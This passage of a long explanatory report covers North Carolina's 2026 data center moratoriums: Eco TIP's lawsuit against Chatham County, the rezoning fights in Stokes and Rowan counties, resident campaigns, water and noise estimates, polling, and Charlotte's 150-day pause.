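Eco TIP also argues that the county based the pause on problems it has no power to fix. Duke and the state's utilities commission control electricity, and TriRiver controls water. The company's objection would be reasonable if the county planned to ration either one through zoning. But county staff also cited noise and environmental effects at the hearing, and *North Carolina Moratoria* lists pollution, greenhouse gas emissions and electronic waste among the county's findings. Zoning can address at least noise, through setbacks and sound limits.

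The statute allows a moratorium to last no longer than the county needs to deal with the problem. Staff scheduled four months of study and then six to eight months to amend the rules, a total of 10 to 12 months, so the one-year moratorium at least matches the planned work. Eco TIP maintains that the amendment process can take less than 90 days. Experience elsewhere in the state supports both sides, since Henderson County wrote its cryptocurrency rules in two months and Buncombe County took 18. The county's position is weaker because, according to Eco TIP, the board chose the one-year length before staff presented the schedule and after the county manager had suggested a shorter period.

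Eco TIP also claims the pause is void because it amounts to down-zoning. It relies on the word "initiated" in the 2024 law, which says no down-zoning amendment may even be initiated without the owner's consent. Eco TIP argues that the pause itself initiated down-zoning because its purpose was to start a process that would end the by-right status of data centers.

The county's best answer is that a pause amends neither the zoning text nor the map, and that no draft amendment existed in February. New rules might be lawful if, for instance, they set noise limits without changing the list of permitted uses. But the company has some useful evidence, since it reports that Thompson told the board in January that new standards would remove data centers from the by-right category.

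### The claims for Eco TIP's own project

Two claims concern vested rights. A development permit can create a vested right, and the legal definition of a development permit includes written approvals, such as zoning permits, that an owner needs before starting development. Eco TIP argues that the October letters meet this definition and immediately gave it a vested right, with no spending required. It also argues that the letters became final because nobody appealed them within 30 days.

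The county could accept that the letters are final but still deny that they are permits, because they interpret the ordinance and don't authorize construction. Eco TIP wanted them because Duke required proof of zoning, not because the county required them before work could begin. The request, as the company quotes it, was for something "comparable to a modern data center" and did not mention cryptocurrency mining, which the county's ordinance treats as a separate use.

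Eco TIP also claims a common-law vested right, based on the money it spent in reliance on earlier approvals. It makes a separate claim under a similar exemption in the moratorium statute. It attached invoices for $11,313,768 and listed 21 earlier approvals from local and state agencies, for work such as demolition, grading, water and sewer lines, a driveway and a sound wall.

All 21 date from 2022 and 2023, before Duke had studied the data center's demand. This timing gives the county its strongest factual argument, because an industrial park needs roads and pipes for any tenant, and the complaint itself describes TIP West as a park meant to attract industrial developers. A permit to demolish an old plant does not commit the county to whatever replaces it. Eco TIP responds that it began the data center project in 2022 and that the statute counts demolition and grading as development. The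 dates could also raise the question of whether work stopped for longer than the 24-month limit, but the company says it never stopped.

Eco TIP argues that the permit choice law entitles it to a decision now. It submitted its site plan at 3:09 p.m. on February 11, at most several hours before the vote. If that application was complete, the company can choose to have it reviewed under the old rules, but the moratorium statute lets the county wait until "permit processing resumes."

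Eco TIP concedes in its complaint that it filed its application with the county's Appearance Commission, which could neither reject the plan nor require changes, and that the zoning ordinance did not require the commission's review. These facts weaken the application, but the company maintains that county staff told it the review was mandatory. If they did, the county would look unfair in arguing that the application never counted.

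Eco TIP also seeks damages under 42 U.S.C. § 1983, the federal civil rights law that allows suits against local governments for violating constitutional rights. To win, it must show that it had a protected property right and that the county interfered with that right arbitrarily. The claim therefore depends on the vested rights claims. Even if those succeed, the county could cite the public hearing, unanimous vote and planned year of study as evidence that it did not act arbitrarily. In Tennessee, a federal judge dismissed a developer's challenge to another data center moratorium partly because the developer had been inconsistent about what kind of property interest it held, but left it free to refile, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*.

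The last claim is for attorney's fees. State law requires a court to award them when a county has violated the permit choice rule or an unambiguous limit on its authority.

### The ruling and the county's new rules

Law360's *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban* reported that a trial judge had exempted the developer from the moratorium. Its summary describes the judge as rejecting the moratorium, which could suggest that the whole pause was struck down, but the headline is more specific. An exemption would leave the pause in force for every other developer in unincorporated Chatham. The developer's claim that it spent money in reliance on earlier approvals is the most direct basis for an exemption, though a finding of vested rights would have the same effect. No appeal or settlement has come to light.

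Even with the exemption, Eco TIP needs building permits to put a data center on the site, and by its own account Duke will not have the power available before 2028.

Chatham County was still at an early stage of writing its rules in late June. Its moratorium page had the first part of a staff report and material from other governments and planning organizations, but no draft rules. The county was roughly on schedule, since the four months set aside for study had just ended. Keeping to the schedule will matter if the county wants to extend the moratorium past February.

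On October 28, Chair Robertson spoke at an event in Pittsboro, the county seat, where local leaders and environmental activists asked Governor Josh Stein for a statewide moratorium on data center construction (Taylor, 2026, *Chatham County Leaders and Environmental Activists Call for Statewide Data Center Moratorium*).

### Consequences for other pauses

A superior court ruling does not bind judges in other counties, so only an appeal could settle these questions for the state. Other judges and county attorneys may still find the reasoning persuasive, but how widely that reasoning applies depends on which claim succeeded.

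An exemption based on Eco TIP's spending would affect few of the early pauses, since Rowan County was the only other place with a known live project at the end of April. A ruling that the October letters were permits would matter much more, because any owner of industrial land could then protect a project from a later pause by asking for a zoning letter and spending almost nothing. That protection would last at least for the year before an unused permit expires. Counties would have reason to word such letters very carefully.

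If a court struck down the ordinance for failing to discuss alternatives, other local moratoriums with thin findings would be open to the same challenge, possibly including Kings Mountain's. Those governments could fix the problem by adopting a better ordinance, although a developer could file an application before it took effect. The down-zoning argument could invalidate the most moratoriums, because if a pause is unlawful whenever it is meant to lead to stricter rules, few would survive in places that already allow data centers by right.

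If the county won on appeal, the ruling would confirm that preparing an industrial site does not by itself protect whatever the owner later decides to build there. But it would mainly give the county more time, because the 2024 law would still prevent the county from taking away TIP West's by-right use without the company's consent.

The cost of a lawsuit can lead a county to abandon a moratorium before a judge rules. Hill County, Texas, rescinded its moratorium within ten days of a developer's federal suit, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. North Carolina's statute, however, gives counties a power to block development that Texas counties generally lack. In Forsyth County, a proposed moratorium failed in the last week of September after the county attorney warned of possible legal challenges (Laissle, 2026, *Forsyth rejects data center moratorium proposal over legal concerns*). Lee County,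 Chatham's southern neighbor, said no moratorium could stop a project already under way there, according to Sandhills News' *Lee County says moratorium can't stop data center* (2026).

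## How residents organized, and what they feared

Residents across North Carolina organized against data centers in 2026, with mixed results. In Stokes County, north of Winston-Salem, opponents got the county to void a rezoning for a data center, but the commissioners refused to adopt a moratorium and later approved the project again. In Rowan County, northeast of Charlotte, residents won a one-year moratorium, but it could not affect the data center they were protesting.

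### Stokes County: a rezoning voided, then approved again

Engineered Land Solutions, a Charlotte company, plans to build a hyperscale campus called Project Delta near Walnut Cove, a town of 1,500 people. The site is about 1,845 acres of forest and farmland on the Dan River. On January 12, 2026, the Stokes County commissioners overruled their planning board and voted 3-2 to rezone it from residential-agricultural to heavy industrial. They also allowed data centers by right on a dozen other properties, according to Inside Climate News' *In N.C., Stokes County Approves a Data Center Rezoning*.

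More than 100 people crowded into the meeting room that night, and about 100 more protested outside, so loudly that viewers could hear them on the livestream. The company had not named a tenant or presented a detailed site plan, but it promised 250 to 500 jobs and $20 million to $40 million a year in tax revenue. At a tax rate of 60 cents per $100 of value, raising that much would require $3.3 billion to $6.7 billion of taxable property. A full hyperscale campus could be worth that much, but without a tenant nobody could know how much of it the company would build.

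The money still mattered in a county where the median income is about $46,000. In *The data center boom — and its tax promises — run into rural resistance*, Skibell (2026) quoted Commissioner Sonya Cox, who voted yes: "Do I want a data center? Not so much." But Cox wanted what the revenue could pay for. Commissioner Rick Morris worried that the land would become a solar farm if the board rejected the data center. The landowner had once proposed a solar farm there and sued the county after the commissioners rejected it.

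Donald Trump carried Stokes County by nearly 60 percentage points in 2024, and all five commissioners are Republicans. In the March primary, Republican voters rejected incumbents who had approved the rezoning, NCLCV reported. On March 12, more than a dozen property owners and two environmental groups, 7 Directions of Service and CleanAIRE NC, sued Stokes County in Superior Court. The Southern Environmental Law Center and the Southern Coalition for Social Justice, both nonprofit legal organizations, represented them. The coalition's case page, *The Hairston Clan, et al. v. Stokes County* (2026), describes the site as ancestral land of the Saura people that later became plantations. Descendants of the families enslaved there still own land nearby.

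The plaintiffs alleged that the county had not properly notified landowners, had not assessed the effects on noise, air, water and historic sites, and had relied on inflated revenue estimates. The rezoning included three acres owned by John Wayne Fulks, who had lived there for 14 years and had not asked for heavy industrial zoning. WHQR (2026) reported that a spokesperson for the developer responded that a loss in court could mean higher taxes and "no raises for teachers." The plaintiffs' attorney, Anne Harvey David, had seen no evidence for the revenue claims.

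On April 13 the Stokes County commissioners voided the rezoning. "We did not follow statutorily mandated timing of our notifications to residents," County Manager Jeff Sanborn said in WHQR's *Stokes County voids data center rezoning after lawsuit* (2026), calling it an oversight. The county conceded only the point about notice, so the claims about water, noise and burial grounds remained undecided.

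Voiding the vote had a legal advantage over rezoning the land back. Returning it from industrial to agricultural use would have been down-zoning, which has required the owner's consent since 2024. If the rezoning was invalid from the start, the owner arguably never had industrial zoning to lose. The county also voided the by-right rule for the other properties, which it might otherwise never have been able to repeal.

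In July the planning board voted 6-1 to recommend a six-month moratorium. Diaz (2026) reported in *Stokes commission rejects six-month data center moratorium* that the commissioners rejected it on July 13. They allowed data centers in heavy manufacturing districts with conditional zoning, by the same 3-2 majority as in January. Every member of the public who spoke was opposed, according to the Southern Coalition for Social Justice (2026), which also criticized the new rules for lacking setbacks and adequate noise limits. The rules were still stricter than January's, because each data center would now need its own vote.

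A moratorium in July would probably have stopped Project Delta for six months, because the project had no valid rezoning and no application on file. The pause would have lasted past December, when newly elected commissioners take office. Instead, the developer applied again the following week, and on September 14 the board approved the project by another 3-2 vote (Laissle (2026), in *Inside Stokes County’s latest vote on the Project Delta data center*).

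Opponents sued again in November, alleging that the commissioners did not thoroughly review research before voting (Laissle, 2026, *Stokes County faces new lawsuit over massive data center project*). This will be harder to prove than a missed notice deadline, since courts usually give elected boards wide latitude in rezoning decisions. The first suit delayed the approval by eight months and led to somewhat stricter rules, but it did not change any commissioner's vote.

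### Rowan County: a pause after the approvals

In Rowan County, residents organized after the commissioners had cast their last required vote. A developer called Red Rock approached the county in 2021 with plans for industrial buildings on about 400 acres on Long Ferry Road, east of Interstate 85, and in 2024 asked to add data centers to the permitted uses. In a Salisbury Post article that Rowan County Democrats (2026) excerpted, the board's chairman, Greg Edds, recalled that "there was not all this angst back then."

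The county had given more notice than the law required. Its planner treated the 2024 request as a rezoning and so had to mail letters to neighbors, when a newspaper notice would ordinarily have been enough. Rowan County (2026) counted six public hearings on the site since 2021, with signs on the road and letters to adjoining owners, though the county manager told the Post there had been eight. Residents who complained of secrecy were therefore only partly right, although few people would have expected an AI data center from a 2022 letter about an industrial park.

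In November 2025 EDC Charlotte LLC bought the land for about $174 million. Edged Energy, the data center developer behind the purchase, soon began work. Residents started a petition and a website, and filled county meetings. The petition warned of heavy water use, pollution and the loss of a rural landscape. On March 26 the county responded that it had paid no incentives, that the developer had named no end user, and that the project needed no further approval from the commissioners.

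The Rowan County Board of Commissioners scheduled a hearing on a one-year moratorium for April 20. Its *Legislative Hearing Notice* (2026) listed seven parcels owned by EDC Charlotte as exempt, so anyone who read it knew in advance that the pause would not apply to the Long Ferry Road site. More than 100 people came, and some protested outside beforehand. They supported the moratorium but wanted it to cover the Edged project, according to a Salisbury Post summary in Ground News' *RoCo passes data center moratorium, over 100 residents express data center opposition*.

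Nearly 30 people spoke. Edds told them that state law exempted the project and that the current work was preparation for a power substation, which could serve any kind of development (WFAE's *Rowan County approves one-year moratorium on new data centers* (2026)). The board had set aside an hour for comments, but the item lasted about two hours and 40 minutes on the meeting's video. Commissioner Craig Pierce walked out before the vote. The others approved the pause unanimously but had to vote a second time because Pierce was absent. By June the county was treating the ordinance as in force and had scheduled another hearing for July 20 to ask residents what standards they wanted.

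The Rowan moratorium gives residents a say in the rules for the next data center. Even without the statute's exemptions, the down-zoning law would have kept the moratorium from doing much about Edged's data center. To influence that project, opponents would have needed to turn out in large numbers at a public meeting in 2024.

Officials in Spencer and East Spencer, the two towns closest to the Long Ferry Road project, welcomed the prospect of a larger tax base. Some opponents of the project were more open to other data centers. In a Salisbury Post column excerpted by Rowan County Democrats (2026), a resident who vowed to keep fighting the project was undecided about a smaller one in Salisbury, the county seat, and approved of how the city was consulting the public. Flexential, a Colorado company, planned to use 36 MW at the Salisbury site for cloud storage, backup and cybersecurity services.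 Carolina Public Press reported that in June the city council changed its rules at the developer's request to allow data centers, with limits on size, noise and water use.

### How campaigns worked, and who joined them

Opponents used much the same methods elsewhere. Carolina Journal, a news outlet of the free-market John Locke Foundation, found Facebook groups, protests and petitions across the state. In Mooresville, north of Charlotte, yard signs opposing a plan to rezone 400 acres had appeared by June 2025. The mayor said the town needed more information before it could discuss the rezoning, according to WFAE's *Proposed Mooresville data center faces delays, pushback from residents* (2025). In Charlotte, volunteers from a socialist party went door to door near one construction site and found that many residents had not heard of it.

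Some petitioners knew the law well. In June, Lee County residents cited the moratorium statute by number in their *Petition for Immediate Moratorium in Lee County, NC* (2026), which also asked for a public hearing and the release of records. *Petition for Moratorium on ALL Data Center Development in Stokes County, NC* (2026), written while the January rezoning still stood, told signers that a moratorium would not shut down Project Delta and asked for 5,000 signatures to pause future approvals.

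Petitions helped mainly by getting people to meetings. Dozens of residents spoke at a 90-minute hearing in Harnett County in May, and none opposed the proposed pause. The commissioners adopted it unanimously (Weaver (2026), in *Harnett County Imposes Moratorium On Data Centers*). Davie County's board, at a packed meeting, also voted unanimously for a one-year pause. One commissioner there objected to the idea of a 600-acre industrial campus "of any kind" in such a small county (WHQR (2026), in *Davie County passes one-year data center moratorium*). In neighboring Forsyth County, commissioners meeting in a crowded room on July 30 voted 5-2 against rezoning land in Rural Hall for a hyperscale data center (Diaz (2026), in *Forsyth Commission votes down Rural Hall data center proposal*).

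Opponents did not always win, even when they drew a crowd. Speakers in Stokes County were as united as those in Harnett County, but they lost. The Stokes commissioners were considering a specific project and had a large revenue estimate to weigh against the opposition.

The campaigns crossed party lines. Opponents in Stokes County included environmental advocates, Native American groups, and descendants of both enslaved people and plantation owners. Many had experience because Walnut Cove residents had fought gas drilling and coal ash dumps. In 2015 an all-Republican county board unanimously adopted a three-year moratorium on fracking, a method of extracting gas from shale. Cindi Olofsson, a resident, told the commissioners in July that on almost any other issue the people in the room would have spent the evening "passionately disagreeing with each other."

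### The statewide campaigns

By summer, some groups wanted the state to act. The North Carolina Environmental Justice Network, a coalition that opposes pollution in poor and minority communities, publicly supported the local moratoriums in June. Its co-director, Rania Masri, said their spread disproved the claim that AI data centers were inevitable. She also objected to corporate subsidies and the use of water and land.

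On October 13, Piedmont Environmental Alliance, Yadkin Riverkeeper, the Carolina Federation and No Data Center Rural Hall called on state lawmakers to pass a two-year moratorium on hyperscale data centers, according to Moody (2026) in *Environmental, political advocates call for data center moratorium in NC*. Forsyth County had already rejected the project in Rural Hall, where No Data Center Rural Hall was organized. Unlike that local decision, a statewide pause would have protected the group from a developer who moved to the next county.

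NC WARN, a Durham group that has long campaigned against Duke Energy's use of fossil fuels, first asked Governor Josh Stein for a moratorium in June. In October it demanded state records on the recruitment of data centers and started a petition for a two-year freeze. In November it released a 30-second video ad that quotes Stein as being "damn excited" about Amazon's planned data center in Richmond County (Heilman (2026), in *Statewide Ads Press NC Governor to Freeze Data Center Development*).

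The quotation dates from 2025, and Stein has since proposed phasing out the state's tax exemptions for data centers. A governor probably could not order the freeze anyway, because the moratorium statute gives that power to local governments, and NC WARN cited no specific law that would let Stein use it statewide. The four Piedmont groups made the more practical demand, since the legislature could enact a statewide pause, although a bill for one had already stalled in a House committee.

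### Water

Mark Ortiz, who helped organize the opposition in Rowan, told Carolina Public Press that the people closest to the site worried most about noise, water use and a "heat island effect." These fears are more justified for some data centers than for others, depending on their size and equipment. According to a comment in the City of Charlotte's June slides, some of the circulating misinformation might be true of hyperscale data centers but not of others.

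A data center's water use depends mostly on its cooling system. Servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which an evaporative system removes by evaporating water. Each gallon carries away about 2.5 kilowatt-hours of heat, so removing all the heat from 1 MW of servers for a day takes roughly 9,500 gallons. At that rate, a 100 MW data center would evaporate 950,000 gallons a day at full load. Actual use is lower in cool weather, when outside air can provide some of the cooling, but operators also need extra water to flush the system and prevent mineral buildup.

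The Watauga planning director's estimate of 1.5 million gallons of water a day is realistic for a data center of about 160 MW that uses evaporative cooling, but far too high for many others.

A closed-loop system circulates the same water between the servers and a cooling unit, and needs little more after it is first filled. If fans blow the heat into the outside air, as in a car's radiator, the data center can use almost no water. Flexential described its 36 MW Salisbury project as "almost waterless," with water used only for sinks and landscaping. An evaporative system for the same capacity could use about 340,000 gallons a day.

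Project Delta's developer also promised a closed loop. Its chief executive, Drew Nations, told commissioners that the campus would take no cooling water from the Dan River and would recycle water from elsewhere. That answers the fear of draining the river, but a closed loop does not necessarily mean low water use, because some systems have a closed loop inside the building and an evaporative cooling tower outside. To limit water use, a local government would do better to set a daily maximum than to require a closed loop.

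These figures for Salisbury and Stokes are developers' plans, so they don't show what an operating data center uses. The promises are technically credible because cooling systems without evaporation are common, but they are dependable only if a permit or zoning condition makes them binding.

### Noise from fans and generators

Reducing water use can increase noise. Without evaporative cooling, a data center has to move more air to shed the same heat, which usually takes more electricity and more fans running day and night.

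Nations promised that Project Delta would not exceed 70 decibels, and compared this to the noise of a dishwasher. Inside Climate News noted that the US Environmental Protection Agency considers 70 decibels, averaged over 24 hours, the maximum safe level. Noise that is safe for hearing can still be very unpleasant to live beside. Buncombe County limits data centers to 55 decibels at the property line. Because the decibel scale is logarithmic, 70 decibels carries about 32 times as much sound energy as 55, and most people would hear it as nearly three times as loud.

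The promise also depends on where the sound is measured. Noise from a single compact source falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so a machine that produced 70 decibels at 200 feet would produce 55 at about 1,100 feet. The sound of a long row of fans fades more slowly. A 70-decibel limit could therefore be reasonable close to the equipment on a site as large as Project Delta's, but not at a neighbor's fence.

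Backup generators add much more noise, but usually for short periods, during power failures and regular tests. The site plan for the data center in Marble includes roughly 170 of them. Ten identical generators at the same distance are 10 decibels louder than one, and 170 would be about 22 decibels louder. They would rarely all run together, and some would be much farther than others from any given house.

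Until Project Delta's campus can connect to Duke Energy's grid, it would run on on-site generators, probably burning natural gas. The generators would run continuously rather than only as backup, releasing carbon dioxide, methane and other pollutants. For the neighbors, this pollution is a stronger objection than the sound of the cooling fans, and the comparison with a dishwasher does not address it.

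### Homes, farms and burial grounds

In Stokes, the people living along the edge of the Project Delta site have the most to lose. Rachel Dillon bought 10 acres there with life insurance money from a son who had died, and planned to leave the land to her other son, Bryce. Only a thin line of trees separates it from the site. "We just built a back porch," Bryce Dillon told Inside Climate News, "so we can look at a data center." Setbacks and wider buffers could reduce the noise and hide some of the buildings, but the Dillons would still have an industrial campus next to their hayfield.

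Nations promised not to build on nearly half of the site, 900 acres of floodplain near the river where archaeologists have found Native American burial grounds. The promise would not necessarily protect graves or village remains on higher ground, and the rules that commissioners adopted in July did not require developers to identify such places before seeking approval. Chad Bailey, whose ancestors were enslaved on the land, raised this in a written statement for the July meeting. His request was reasonable because a survey costs little compared with a data center and nobody can restore a grave site after grading.

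The heat island that Ortiz mentioned is harder to assess. A 100 MW data center releases 100 MW of heat, but outside air disperses it, and the effect on a nearby yard would depend on the wind and the site's layout.

The industry responds to concerns about neighborhoods mainly by citing economic benefits. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, a trade association, told Carolina Public Press that data centers delivered more than $1.3 billion in state and local taxes in 2024. Salisbury officials also pointed to property taxes that pay for roads, schools and police. Those benefits reach a whole city or state, while the noise and the view affect a few dozen households, so both sides can be right about the same project.

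### What the polls found

People who attend hearings are a small and unusually motivated part of the public. The best evidence of what everyone else thinks comes from Elon University, which polled 800 North Carolina adults in March and again in July. In March, Elon University Poll's *Survey of North Carolina Adults* (2026) described data centers as "typically large buildings that contain computers and their infrastructure" and asked whether respondents would support or oppose a large one "in your local community." The wording is fairly neutral and doesn't mention AI, water, jobs or taxes.

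Opposition to data centers rose from 44% in March to 53% in July, according to Elon University Poll's *Elon Poll* (2026). Each poll had a margin of error of about 4.4 points, so chance would not easily explain the nine-point rise, though it could explain the four-point fall in support. YouGov conducted both polls online with volunteer panels, weighting the results to match the state's population. Jason Husser, the poll's director, said data centers had become less popular across major political and demographic groups.

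Two other polls give context for the Elon results. NCLCV's *Poll Shows Public Concern Over Energy Costs & Data Centers* describes a statewide voter poll by the NCLCV Foundation, an environmental group, that added extra respondents from counties with existing or proposed data centers. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reports that national opposition to new local data centers rose 12 points between spring and summer.

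| Poll | Respondents | Support | Oppose | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon University Poll, March 13-20 | 800 North Carolina adults | 24% | 44% | 32% |
| Elon University Poll, July 23-31 | 800 North Carolina adults | 20% | 53% | 27% |
| NCLCV Foundation, statewide | North Carolina voters | 33% | 48% | 19% |
| NCLCV Foundation, most affected counties | Voters in those counties | 35% | 52% | 13% |
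| Annenberg Public Policy Center, summer | US adults | 14% | 61% | 25% |

The national rise suggests that local disputes only partly explain the change in North Carolina. The NCLCV Foundation's results also suggest this. Opposition, which NCLCV emphasizes, is stronger in the most affected counties, but support is slightly higher there too. The gap between opposition and support is 17 points in those counties and 15 statewide, so living near a data center or a proposed site seems to make people more likely to have an opinion without changing the balance of opinion much.

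The foundation asked respondents to choose the three most important impacts of data centers, and 58% chose the cost of electricity, 43% the availability of clean drinking water, and 41% the local economy. The local economy ranked far below electricity costs but only two points below water, although NCLCV presents economic effects as far less important to voters than energy and water.

Voters may also favor policies that would be unpopular with people who live near data centers. WSOC-TV's *Poll* reported that more than 78% of likely voters in a Carolina Journal poll wanted data centers to generate their own power. Project Delta would do that at first, using generators close to its neighbors in Walnut Cove.

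## Charlotte: from a refused hearing to a pause until October 2027

Charlotte acted later than Canton, Apex or Rowan County, and it had fewer options. Its zoning rules already allowed data centers in several districts, and developers had approval for two hyperscale campuses before the city council considered a pause. In April 2026, the council refused to hold a hearing. It adopted a 150-day pause in June and voted in October to extend it to October 18, 2027.

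### A small project and a large petition

The dispute began with a project much smaller than either campus. American Tower, a telecommunications company, owns 58 acres on Hood Road in east Charlotte, near the Reedy Creek Nature Preserve. Turner's *Company behind controversial new data center in east Charlotte* (2026) reports that the company already runs a communications tower and a small data storage facility there. The company asked the city to rezone the property to add a data center of up to 40,000 square feet. WFAE's *East Charlotte residents protest data center development during rezoning hearing* (2026) reported that the company described the project as a fraction of the size of a hyperscale data center.

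The local Party for Socialism and Liberation, a group of about 60 people, started a petition, *Stop the data center in east Charlotte's backyard*, asking the council to reject the rezoning and support a moratorium in residential zones. The citywide pause the council eventually adopted was broader. WSOC-TV's *East Charlotte residents oppose new data center project* reported more than 3,200 signatures, and by late May there were nearly 6,000. The party's volunteers also went door to door near a construction site.

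Many of the signers worried about water, because the city was under drought restrictions. WCCB's *Thousands oppose a data center in residential East Charlotte* quoted a resident who found the project "even more disturbing" for that reason. City staff later put the project's power demand at 3 MW. Even cooling 3 MW of servers entirely by evaporation would take only about 28,500 gallons of water a day, roughly what 95 homes use. The stronger objection was to the location, since houses and a park surround the property.

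About 15 people protested outside the government center on April 20, the day the council had been due to hear the rezoning. American Tower had already asked for a delay to May 18 so it could meet with residents, and later moved the date again, to June 15.

### The tie on April 27

At-large council member Dimple Ajmera, who lives near the American Tower site, moved on April 27 to hold a public hearing on data centers. The council could not adopt a moratorium without one. The vote was 5-5, as Government Technology's *Charlotte, N.C., Mayor’s Vote Chills Data Center Moratorium* recounts:

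- **For:** Ajmera, Joi Mayo, JD Mazuera Arias, LaWana Slack-Mayfield and Victoria Watlington.
- **Against:** Dante Anderson, Ed Driggs, Malcolm Graham, James Mitchell and Kimberly Owens.

Mayor Vi Lyles, who votes only to break ties, voted no. "I just don't feel comfortable talking about something without having some research," she said, and put a discussion of data centers on the agenda for May 11. Staff would not have recommendations for another three to six months.

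The members who voted no said they might support a moratorium later. Driggs first wanted to know which projects were planned. Owens didn't want to hear from a room full of people before understanding the issue, and was concerned that driving data centers offshore could be riskier than giving them good locations in Charlotte. Mazuera Arias, whose district includes the American Tower site, was "deeply frustrated" because he had raised the issue of data centers with the city attorney when he took office in December. Slack-Mayfield had raised it in 2023.

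A hearing is one way to get information, so a lack of information is a better reason to delay a moratorium than to delay a hearing. But Driggs had a point about the pipeline, because notice of a hearing gives developers time to file under the old rules. A council that doesn't know who is ready to file can't judge that risk.

Renee Johnson, the eleventh council member, was absent on April 27. In June she praised the moratorium as "people-first leadership," so the motion might well have passed 6-5 if she had attended.

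### The reversal in May

On May 11, two weeks after refusing to hold a hearing, the council heard a staff presentation and voted to schedule one for May 26, with a target of June 8 for a vote on a 150-day moratorium.

Staff told the council that one data center under construction near University Place, in northeast Charlotte, could use up to 1.2 million gallons of water a day in summer. Turner (2026), in *Charlotte City Council weighs data center moratorium amid water, power concerns*, compared that to the use of about 4,000 homes. The site is almost certainly the PowerHouse campus, the only large project in that area on the city's list. Its average daily use over the whole year would be lower. A campus of 300 MW or more would need nearly 3 million gallons a day if it relied entirely on evaporation for cooling, so either the estimate covers only part of the campus or the developer plans to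 cool much of it another way.

About 50 people protested outside the hearing on May 26, and 36 signed up to speak inside. Five opposed a moratorium, according to Bisnow's *Charlotte Locals Speak Out Against Data Centers*. The crowd shouted over Collin Brown, a land use attorney who called data centers critical infrastructure like utilities and roads. It also booed Larry Shaheen, a real estate lawyer, who said data centers bring in significant tax revenue and that the council could not stop a project already under construction. His legal claim was correct, at least for projects with valid approvals.

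Supporters of a pause disagreed about what should follow it. Some wanted a permanent ban, or wanted the city to rescind approvals it had already given. Others wanted specific rules, which Public Radio East's *Charlotte residents demand moratorium on data centers during public hearing* (2026) described. Robert Dawkins of Action NC, a community advocacy group, wanted on-site renewable energy, strict limits on water use, and agreements that give neighborhoods a share of the benefits. Kasey Moraveck of the Southern Environmental Law Center suggested treating hyperscale data centers as a new industrial use that needs a special use permit. That would give residents a hearing on projects now allowed by right, but it could conflict with the down-zoning law.

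The council had changed its position less than it appears from the votes. In April it rejected a hearing, not a moratorium, and the May briefing supplied some of the information that Lyles and Driggs had asked for. The campaign is probably why the council acted so quickly, when it could easily have waited for the staff recommendations due in late summer or fall. WHQR's *Charlotte City Council to host public meeting on 150-day data center moratorium* (2026) traced the rising tension to American Tower's request. Douglas Welton, who chairs the planning commission, thought fear of data centers was the main reason for the moratorium.

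Local politics may have helped too. Fahey (2026), in *Data center pause highlights growth debate*, expected a very competitive mayoral race in 2027, in which candidates would need the support of influential Democratic groups. In May the council had also voted 6-5 to reject a toll lane project on Interstate 77 that the Charlotte Regional Business Alliance wanted. Graham, usually considered friendly to business, voted against the toll lanes after hearing from residents of west Charlotte.

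### The vote on June 8

The council approved the moratorium unanimously, and the crowd cheered. WFAE's *Charlotte City Council approves 150-day data center moratorium* quoted Watlington as hoping it would help everyone "align on the facts" before deciding on policy. Fahey reported that it was probably the first citywide moratorium on new development in Charlotte's modern history. Johnson recalled that the word "moratorium" had been off limits a year earlier.

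The moratorium stopped the city from accepting, processing or approving applications for new "telecommunications and data storage facilities," the term for data centers in Charlotte's development ordinance. It was to end on November 5, or sooner if the council adopted new standards. Staff proposed exempting facilities, such as ordinary server rooms, that mainly serve the internal operations of a business, hospital or government office, as long as they do not sell data processing to outside users.

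Charlotte staff outlined the legal findings in slides for the June 1 committee meeting (City of Charlotte, 2026). They cited environmental effects, energy and water use, the growing size of data centers and the city's limited authority under the down-zoning law. Like Chatham County's ordinance, the outline listed no alternatives to a moratorium. The city's limited authority could help explain why no alternative was adequate, but only if the ordinance makes that argument.

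Developers objected more to what might follow than to the 150 days. Rob Nanfelt, who leads the Real Estate and Building Industry Coalition, supported a task force to advise on new rules but distrusted the council's intentions. WFAE's *Charlotte votes raise questions about business influence and ‘the Charlotte Way’* (2026) reported that, in a newsletter before the vote, he had described "radical and angry socialists" at the hearing. Susanna Chen, one of the party members, told WFAE that AI would greatly benefit people and that the problem was how companies were building data centers. Ajmera answered the business criticism by comparing the pause to the due diligence a company does before it invests.

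### What the pause stopped

Staff listed four projects in the pipeline on June 1:

| Project | Building size | Power demand | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerHouse, University City | 1.25 million sq ft | 300-500 MW | Exempt | Council approved a site plan in 2023 |
| Digital Realty, Moore's Chapel, near the airport | 2.34 million sq ft, plus 224,000 sq ft of offices | 400 MW | Exempt | Council approved a site plan in 2025 |
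| Digital Realty, uptown | 165,000 sq ft | 12 MW | Exempt | By-right project already in permitting |
| American Tower, Hood Road | Up to 40,000 sq ft | 3 MW | Paused | Rezoning not yet approved |

The exempt projects total at least 712 MW. The pause therefore stopped less than 0.5% of the known capacity, although it also blocks any developer who had not yet applied. Public Radio East reported that the two campuses would each be larger than any data center now operating in North Carolina.

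The council had approved both campuses through conditional rezonings, which gave the developers vested rights. Watlington explained in a social media post before the vote that the city could not take such approvals back, according to WFAE's *Charlotte City Council will hold a vote* (2026). The June vote did not help Antoinette Mingo, who lives less than two miles from the University City site. "We have to suffer the consequences," she told WSOC-TV in *Charlotte leaders pass 150-day moratorium on data centers*.

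It is unclear whether the exemption covers all of PowerHouse. Axios' *City of Charlotte bans new data center construction for 150 days* (2026) described only the first phase as exempt, but the staff list does not divide the project into phases. If the 2023 plan covers only the first phase, the developer would have to wait until the pause ends to apply to build more.

Deputy City Manager Alyson Craig said the city would exempt any project, including smaller ones, if its developer submitted a full set of construction plans before the moratorium took effect, according to *Charlotte City Council inches closer to 150-day data center moratorium* (Montes Lara, 2026).

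The staff list gives the status of American Tower's rezoning for an east Charlotte data center as "Paused" and says it can resume when the moratorium ends. On June 12, WSOC-TV's *Charlotte delays data center hearing after 150‑day moratorium* (2026) confirmed that the project's public hearing would not take place for months. North Carolina Construction News' *Charlotte City Council approves 150-day moratorium on data centers*, however, included an east Charlotte data center among the approved projects that would go ahead. The council could not have approved American Tower's rezoning by the time of the moratorium vote, because a notice from the City of Charlotte (2026) scheduled the hearing for June 15, a week after the vote. The company's existing tower and data storage facility can keep operating.

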